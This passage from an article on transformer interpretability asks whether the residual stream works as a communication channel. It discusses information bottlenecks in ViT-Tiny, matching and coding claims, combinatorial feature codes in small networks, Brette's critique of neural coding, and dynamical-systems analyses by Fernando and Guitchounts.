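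The network, ViT-Tiny, has 12 layers with three heads each and a 192-dimensional stream. It sorted photographs into 100 classes using the average of all the patches' final vectors. Murphy placed a separate bottleneck after each of the 36 heads. In each bottleneck, a small encoder converts the head's output $\Delta$ into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each dimension of a code. The network draws a random code $z$ from the Gaussian distribution they define, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an update for the stream.

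Without further pressure, the encoder could make the noise negligible. Murphy therefore trained the network to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\beta\sum_{h,i}\mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_{h,i},\sigma_{h,i}^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and the sum covers every head $h$ and patch $i$. In one dimension, the KL divergence from standard Gaussian noise is

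$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big)\text{ nats}.$$

If a head always produces $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the penalty is zero and the code is pure noise. To transmit anything, the head has to vary the mean or reduce the noise, and both incur a penalty scaled by the coefficient $\beta$.

The cost agrees with Shannon's formula when the channel is used efficiently. Suppose $\sigma$ is always 0.5, so the noise has power 0.25, and $\mu$ follows a Gaussian distribution with power 0.75 across patches. The average cost is then ½ ln 4, or 0.69 nats, which is 1 bit. Shannon's formula also gives 1 bit, since the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

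### How much communication the task needs

Murphy trained a separate network for each value of $\beta$. The network at one extreme had no attention and processed every patch alone. It classified 69.2% of the images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified network. All the communication between patches therefore raised accuracy by only nine percentage points on this task.

Communicating about one nat per ten patches, summed over all heads, raised accuracy by one to two points, and about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more. Over much of the range, accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each further point required several times as much communication as the one before. With no penalty on information, the network's accuracy came within about one point of the unmodified network's. The bottlenecks themselves probably account for the difference.

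Communication also made the patches' predictions agree more. Without attention, the patches of one image often predicted more than 50 different classes, by a measure that gives less weight to rare predictions. This number fell steadily as the penalty on information decreased.

When information was expensive, most heads transmitted nothing. Murphy counts a head as active if it spends more than 0.01 nats on at least one patch in the test images:

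| Price of information ($\beta$) | Active heads, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

At the highest penalty on information, only one head was active, and it was in the last layer. It transmitted less than half a nat for 99% of patches. Its code used essentially one dimension, so its message was a single positive or negative number. Patches whose numbers were most negative tended to be parts of repeated patterns, which suggests that the head marks a patch when similar ones appear elsewhere in the image.

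To test this, Murphy picked 1,024 patches and pasted copies of each into 4, 16 or 64 other places in its image. The patch itself stayed the same, but the head's message moved further in the negative direction as the number of copies increased. The head also attended to the copies. One of the four active heads at $\beta=4$ responded the same way, but another that Murphy tested did not. All three networks trained at $\beta=10$ from different random starts developed a head that seems to detect repetition, and these heads' messages were very similar.

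These networks first communicate a simple fact about the rest of the image that cannot be determined from any single patch. The attention heads' functions became harder to identify when 14 or more heads were active. A later version of the work, *Transformers as Communication Systems*, extends the method to networks that learn from images without labels.

### Why the bits are an upper bound

Murphy's numbers are costs, and the cost can exceed the information that a head transmits. On average,

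$$\text{cost}=I(\Delta;z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over all patches and images. If a head produced $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$ for every patch, it would cost 2 nats per patch and transmit nothing, because the message would never change. Training discourages such waste, but nothing guarantees that it removes all of it.

Even the mutual information $I(\Delta;z)$ may exceed the information one patch receives from the others. A head can attend to the patch it writes to, in which case part of its message was already in that patch's stream. If two heads send the same message, the total counts it twice. Communication between patches is therefore at most what Murphy reports, and may be considerably less.

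The measurements in bits also describe networks trained with a penalty on information. Others have inserted bottlenecks into finished networks, but as Murphy notes, this tests a network under disturbances it never encountered in training. Training with the bottlenecks avoids that problem, though the network may then learn a different solution than it would without them. The network with one active head shows that a single, mostly silent head can improve on no attention. An unmodified ViT-Tiny has 36 heads and no penalty for using them, so its heads may send far more information than the task requires. Without noise, it still has no finite channel capacity to compare that amount with.

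## Does channel-coding language describe what was learned or restate the architecture?

When researchers call the residual stream a communication channel, they may be making any of three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Additivity** | The stream is a sum that components read through matrices and add to. | A component that overwrites the stream or reads it in some other way |
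| **Matching** | Training aligns particular writers with particular readers, and the model depends on these links. | Trained weights that are no better aligned than untrained ones, or links that one can cut without consequence |
| **Coding** | The network protects its signals with redundancy, and its readers decode them in a way that suits the noise. | Signals without redundancy, or redundancy that stays the same whatever the noise |

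One can check additivity by reading the program that runs the model. Matching and coding require measurements on trained networks.

### The restatement argument

A critic could object that the channel language says nothing about what a network has learned. The argument has three premises:

1. In every ordinary residual network, the stream is a sum that components read through matrices.
2. This holds for any weights, including the random ones that a network has before training.
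3. A description that fits every possible set of weights can't explain why a trained network behaves differently from an untrained one.

It follows that additivity explains nothing about what a network has learned, but additivity is still useful. Researchers need it to calculate virtual weights, and it implies that signals must overlap when there are more of them than dimensions. The argument doesn't apply to matching and coding, because neither follows from the first premise.

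Effects of the residual stream's additive structure can be mistaken for something the model learned in training. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the stream of Llama 3.1 8B before every attention and MLP layer. Most coordinates correlated strongly from one recording point to the next, typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They found this surprising in a stream without a privileged basis, but high correlations are expected when each layer adds only a small vector to the stream. If a layer's write to a coordinate has a standard deviation 30% as large as the coordinate's own and is uncorrelated with it, the correlation between the coordinate's values before and after the write is $1/\sqrt{1+0.3^2}$, or 0.96, whatever the layer computes.

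An untrained copy of a model helps to show which patterns arise without training. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, used one for OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training checkpoints. They grouped the stream's coordinates into communities whose activity is correlated, and calculated each layer's Jacobian, which describes how the layer passes on small changes in the stream. The communities captured more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes did. This also held in all 32 layers of the untrained model, where the effect was larger than in any trained model they tested, so it isn't by itself evidence of learned organisation.

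### Matching could have failed

The restatement argument doesn't apply to matching, because random weights satisfy additivity without showing any matching. In Wang's experiments, matching differed from chance only in the trained models. In GPT-2 small, removing one or two dimensions between particular heads also changed which name the model attended to.

Even if successful training must somehow align any components that a task requires to cooperate, as the critic might reply, that doesn't determine which components cooperate or how many dimensions they use. Merullo and colleagues found narrow channels for query and value composition but none for the pair of heads they tested for key composition, so these details are not inevitable.

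Fernando and Guitchounts tested a version of matching that mostly failed. For each layer, they compared the 64 directions in which its Jacobian produces the strongest output with the 64 directions to which the next layer responds most strongly. They measured overlap with the projection kernel that Yamagiwa and colleagues used to compare heads, divided by 64. This measure is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and averages 64/4,096, or 0.016, for random ones. The table shows the measured averages as multiples of chance. Each layer passes the stream through unchanged and adds its own output to it, so the last column covers only the added part.

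| Model | Whole layer | Added part only |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 2.0 | **3.8** |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 1.05 | 1.2 |

If two neighbouring layers shared a single direction perfectly and were otherwise unrelated, the overlap would roughly double. Neighbouring layers in Llama therefore share, on average, less than one direction beyond chance. In OLMo the added parts share the equivalent of about three, and up to nine in the middle layers. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, this supports the idea of a shared workspace, in which layers do not simply pass their output to the next layer. They also cite an earlier study of more than 30 models that did find alignment between layers, and more of it in models with better benchmark scores. That study examined only the added parts, which can't explain the difference because Llama is near chance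 in both columns.

The test compares only neighbouring layers, so it misses links between distant layers, which include many of those that stand out on Wang's map of GPT-2 small. It also covers only the strongest directions, so it misses links like the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small, which travels along components that are not the strongest in their heads.

The third, more serious omission is query and key composition, the two types of composition that Wang found mostly above chance. The Jacobians describe a layer that processes a single token. A head with only one position to read gives it an attention weight of 1 whatever the scores are, so changes to its queries and keys have no effect. The test therefore counts against a simple relay from each layer to the next, but hardly against selective links between heads.

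### Where Shannon's setting differs

The coding claim is harder to state for a transformer, because Shannon's theory is about reproducing messages, and a component in a transformer seldom needs to reproduce one. Suppose two heads each write a 1 along the same direction when they detect their feature, and a neuron reads the sum $x_1+x_2$. If the sum is 1, the neuron can't tell which feature is present. An engineer would call this a collision. But if the neuron's task is to detect both features together, it can calculate

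$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The overlap that destroys the separate messages has done part of the computation.

Training also adjusts writers and readers together. Engineers can design an encoder and a decoder together too, but they know beforehand which messages the pair must carry. In a transformer, training determines both what a component's output represents and how the component writes it. The model's final prediction is the only independent standard for judging whether a reading is wrong.

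Finally, nothing specifies what counts as noise in the residual stream. Interference is a poor substitute for random noise because training can change its source, whereas a radio engineer can't control the thunderstorm that causes static. Dropout does add a known kind of noise during training, but the evidence that networks become redundant in response comes mostly from image models.

These differences mean the capacity theorem doesn't apply directly, but they don't rule out codes. Part of coding theory doesn't involve probabilities and only requires that codewords differ in enough places. For example, sending each bit three times protects against any single error, whatever caused it. A network without random noise could use codes of this type to keep its signals distinguishable.

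### Codes that compute

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose that networks represent features with codes and also use these codes to compute. According to their feature channel coding hypothesis, a layer assigns each feature it computes a set of neurons, which is the feature's code. All the feature's inputs connect to these neurons, and each neuron performs the same calculation. To detect inputs 3 and 6 together, for instance, a layer could connect both to neurons 4 and 10, which would each calculate $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_6-1)$. Different codes may share neurons. The longer the codes, the less it matters if one neuron responds to the wrong inputs.

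Adler had previously helped to construct such networks by hand. To find out whether training produces them, the team trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons to detect whether both members of any of eight pairs were active. The two inputs of a pair ended up with nearly identical weights in all the neurons that counted as evidence for "yes". One pair had a code of six neurons. Two inputs from different pairs might also share a couple of these neurons, but neurons that counted as evidence for "no" offset the false signal.

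The codes were clear enough to read the task from the weights. Adler and colleagues matched each input to the one whose weights were most similar in absolute size. Given enough training data, this almost always identified every pair correctly.

The network had two neurons for every pair, enough to give each pair its own, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why the codes overlap. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber non-overlapping ones.

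A larger experiment used networks with 32 inputs that had to detect groups of four. The researchers varied the number of groups from 2 to 64 and the number of neurons from 16 to 64, with ten random tasks for each combination. They counted the "yes" neurons with positive weights from all four inputs of a group. With 64 neurons and four groups, each group had 14 such neurons. Random signs would give about two, since about half of the 64 neurons are "yes" neurons and each has a one in 16 chance of four positive weights.

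The codes got shorter as the number of groups increased. Errors appeared at about the point where there were as many groups as neurons, when the average code had shrunk to between 1.5 and 2 neurons. Adler and colleagues conclude that the codes no longer fit and that the network has no "Plan B". Their explanation is a counting argument. With $j$ neurons, $\ell$ inputs and $k$ groups, the "yes" neurons have about $j\ell/4$ positive weights in total. Each neuron in a code uses four of them, so the average code length is at most about

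$$\frac{j\ell}{16k}.$$

For $j=\ell=k=32$, this gives 2, which is also what they measured.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, partly because the formula gives an estimate rather than a true ceiling. It counts each positive weight towards only one group, but with 32 groups each input already belongs to four on average. With 64 groups and 32 neurons, the formula allows one neuron per group, which random signs would supply anyway. More groups also make the task harder, so the errors may have causes other than shorter codes. An experiment that shortened the codes without changing the task would isolate the effect of shorter codes.

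A simple vision task provides better evidence that the codes matter. A network with 128 inputs and 128 neurons was trained to detect whether a row contained four adjacent dots. Adler and colleagues extracted a code for each possible position from the weights. Each code used about 13 neurons, and codes overlapped by two to three neurons on average. The researchers then wrote a decoder that used only these neurons. It missed 7.7% of the rows that contained four adjacent dots and raised false alarms in 6.8% of the others, compared with 1.7% and 0.7% for the whole network. It also located the four dots exactly in 83% of cases, although the network was trained only to give a yes-or-no answer.

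All these codes are in the neurons of small networks, most with one hidden layer. None of the networks was a transformer, and, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, none computed many more features than it had neurons.

### A network that learned binary codewords

In 2026, experimenters obtained codes in a network with more features than neurons. It had 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs, and each output had to be the ReLU of the corresponding input. On average, two inputs were active. When trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half of the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, but when trained with the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well.

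A small calculation shows why the exponent matters. Suppose the network can either ignore half the features, with an error of 1 on those and 0 on the rest, or share its neurons among all the features, with an error of 0.8 on each. Ignoring half the features gives a lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.64), but sharing gives a lower average fourth power of the error (0.41 versus 0.5). The experimenters got the shared solution with every exponent above 2 that they tried.

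In that solution, each input has large positive weights to between five and seven neurons and small negative weights to the others. The large weights form a binary codeword, much like the random codes in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. When the experimenters moved one input's activity onto another input's neurons, the output matched the input those neurons normally encode. The output weights were close to a pseudoinverse of the input weights, a standard way to undo a linear mixture as far as possible.

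The experimenters also rebuilt the network from codewords and just three numbers: the size of a large weight, the size of a small weight, and the scale of the output.

| Codewords | Loss compared with the trained network |
|---|---|
| Learned | 1.13 |
| Designed, five neurons each, with little overlap | **1.12** |
| Random, five neurons each | 1.90 |

So the choice of neurons for each input hardly matters, as long as the codewords overlap little. The remaining 12 to 13% depends on the exact weights, which the experimenters could only partly explain.

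Of these trained networks, this one comes closest to fitting the coding claim, because it has distinct codewords, redundancy and a decoder that suits them. But the code appeared because the loss function changed, without any noise, so its redundancy is not a response to noise. Language models train with yet another loss, cross-entropy, and the experiment doesn't show which solution that would favour. A direct test would be to train the same network with different amounts of dropout and check whether more dropout produces longer codewords.

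### Old warnings about information theory

Information theory spread to biology, psychology and economics within eight years of its publication, and Shannon (1956) responded with a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon*. He expected many of the theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields, but he wrote that applying them is "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and requires hypotheses and experiments. For example, if a person sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact, and researchers have to test it in many situations.

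Matching has begun to meet this standard, since researchers have stated it precisely and compared it with untrained networks. Ideal decoding has not, because nobody has shown that a component of a language model reads a signal as well as the interference allows.

Neuroscientists have debated a similar metaphor for much longer. They commonly say that neurons encode stimuli and that the brain decodes the result. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) argues that this metaphor is an unsound basis for theories of brain function. The journal published 27 commentaries, and Brette replied to them in *Neural coding* (2019).

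One of his objections is that the metaphor confuses the experimenter with the organism. Heart cells fire faster when an animal runs, but hardly anyone would say that the heart encodes running speed. An experimenter who knows how a stimulus affects a neuron can use the neuron's activity to infer the stimulus, but this doesn't show that anything in the brain does the same. The objection applies equally to a researcher who trains a classifier to detect French text from the residual stream and concludes that the model represents French.

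Researchers can test this in a transformer because they know the matrix through which every component reads. They can check whether a component responds to a given direction, then change the signal and observe the effect. The inhibition signal in GPT-2 small passed both tests. Matching concerns the model components that read the signal, and it doesn't depend on what an outside observer can infer.

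Brette also points out that a decoder, in the literal sense, turns a signal back into the original kind of message, and the brain doesn't turn its activity back into stimuli. The objection applies equally to transformers. A mover head that receives an inhibition signal attends somewhere else rather than recovering a statement about names.

He does accept the communication metaphor for problems of communication, such as the optic nerve, a bottleneck through which signals flow mostly in one direction, from the eye to the brain. The residual stream fits this description rather well, because signals pass only from earlier to later layers during a single prediction, and many thousands of neurons share a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions.

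In a reply to Brette, Bjorn Merker would reserve "code" for a correspondence that is arbitrary, meaning that a different assignment would work as well. His example is the genetic code. The binary codewords of 2026 meet this condition, since designed codewords worked as well as the learned ones. Another reply, *Modest and immodest neural codes* (2019), argues that Brette's arguments work only against the codes that neuroscientists ascribe to signals, not against "modest" codes that neurons may learn themselves. It adds that modest codes probably explain only a modest amount. The inhibition signal looks like a modest code, since it explains one step of one task.

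Keijzer (2019), in *Is “the brain” a helpful metaphor for neuroscience?*, sides with Brette and calls for a more radical break. He objects partly because the coding metaphor treats an organism as a device that turns inputs into outputs. This objection matters less for a transformer, which is such a device. Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, consider coding an insufficient guide for building artificial intelligence. In Brette's summary, they credit recent progress to the study of learning, control and optimisation instead. Even if the metaphor contributes little to building a network, it may still help to analyse one.

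Justin Garson, another commentator, defended the metaphor as a source of questions, arguing that it helped Edgar Adrian, a pioneer of nerve recording, ask how a neuron's firing depends on a stimulus. Brette replied that meteorologists relate air pressure to rain without mentioning codes. Both arguments could also be made about the residual stream. The channel metaphor led Elhage and colleagues to composition scores, but a mathematician could have defined those scores without it.

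### Refining a prediction step by step

If the channel description is useful, it should make predictions that other descriptions don't. One popular alternative is that the stream holds a draft of the next-token prediction, which each layer improves. The main evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream after a middle layer, skipping the layers that remain. In GPT-2, this often gives sensible guesses about the next token, and the guesses settle in earlier layers when the token is easy to predict.

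In an informal experiment on about 200 GPT-2 predictions, a single direction accounted for roughly 88% of the stream's variation across layers. About 77% of the time, that direction corresponded to the token the model finally predicted. However, the stream's vectors usually get larger with depth, so the last few dominate this kind of calculation, and the final vector determines the prediction by definition.

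In the strong form of this description, the whole stream is a provisional prediction of the next token. The channel view instead predicts signals that mainly affect later components, such as the information about the previous token that an induction head reads. The strong form doesn't account for that information, or for the signal GPT-2 small uses to mark a repeated name.

In the weaker form, the stream contains a draft of the next-token prediction along with other information. This is compatible with the channel view, because the unembedding matrix is then one more component that reads from the stream. Both descriptions can apply to the same signal, since later components may also use an early guess about the next token, as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small does.

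### The stream as a dynamical system

The other alternative treats layers as steps in time. The update

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

then describes a point moving through a space of several thousand dimensions, and one can ask whether its path is stable. This is the approach that Fernando and Guitchounts took in 2025. They plotted each coordinate of Llama's stream against its rate of change and found that it circled about 11 times on its way through the model. After they shuffled the order of the layers, the circling disappeared. But a quantity that fluctuates smoothly tends to circle in such a plot, because it moves right when its rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. Shuffling destroys this smoothness along with anything training may have added, so an untrained network would have been a better comparison.

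Their 2026 work includes that comparison, but one of its results is open to a similar doubt. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the layers' Jacobians are complex, which indicates rotation. But a matrix of the same size with independent Gaussian entries has on average only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are also complex.

In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts moved Llama's residual stream to other points in a plane and followed it through later layers. When they moved it in the middle layers, it tended to return towards its usual path. They suggest that the model forms "stable computational channels", using "channel" to mean a path that the whole vector follows. This stability conflicts with the view of the stream as a communication channel, which has to keep different inputs distinct. A stable path draws vectors together, and if they all returned to the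 same path, the stream could not carry a message.

In 2026, they measured how far this goes by multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers. The effective rank of the product indicates how many directions of change in the input still matter at the end:

| Model | Effective rank, all layers together |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | **6.7** |

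So training makes the model far more selective about the changes it passes on. Fernando and Guitchounts go too far in interpreting the result as an upper limit on the number of independent features that can get from the embedding to the output, because a low effective rank doesn't rule out recovering more signals. A matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.1 by their formula, yet without noise a reader could recover all three signals. These Jacobians also leave out everything that attention brings from other positions.

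The dynamical analysis supports the channel view in one respect. A component that reads along one direction and writes along a perpendicular one has only zero eigenvalues, so its effect belongs to the non-normal part of a matrix. The effective rank of Llama's Jacobians rose from 7 to 45 when Fernando and Guitchounts removed this part, and to 216 when they replaced it with random numbers of the same overall size. The narrowing therefore depends on how training arranged the transfer of signals between directions, which the matching claim is also about.

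The two approaches disagree more about what counts as an explanation. Brette objects to explaining a system of many coupled parts by the effect of one part on another, and Fernando and Guitchounts suspect that computation in transformers is distributed and can't be localised. But a plot of the stream's overall path can miss signals that matter. When Franco and Crovella removed signals between heads in GPT-2 small, the path hardly changed, but the model got worse at naming the indirect object.
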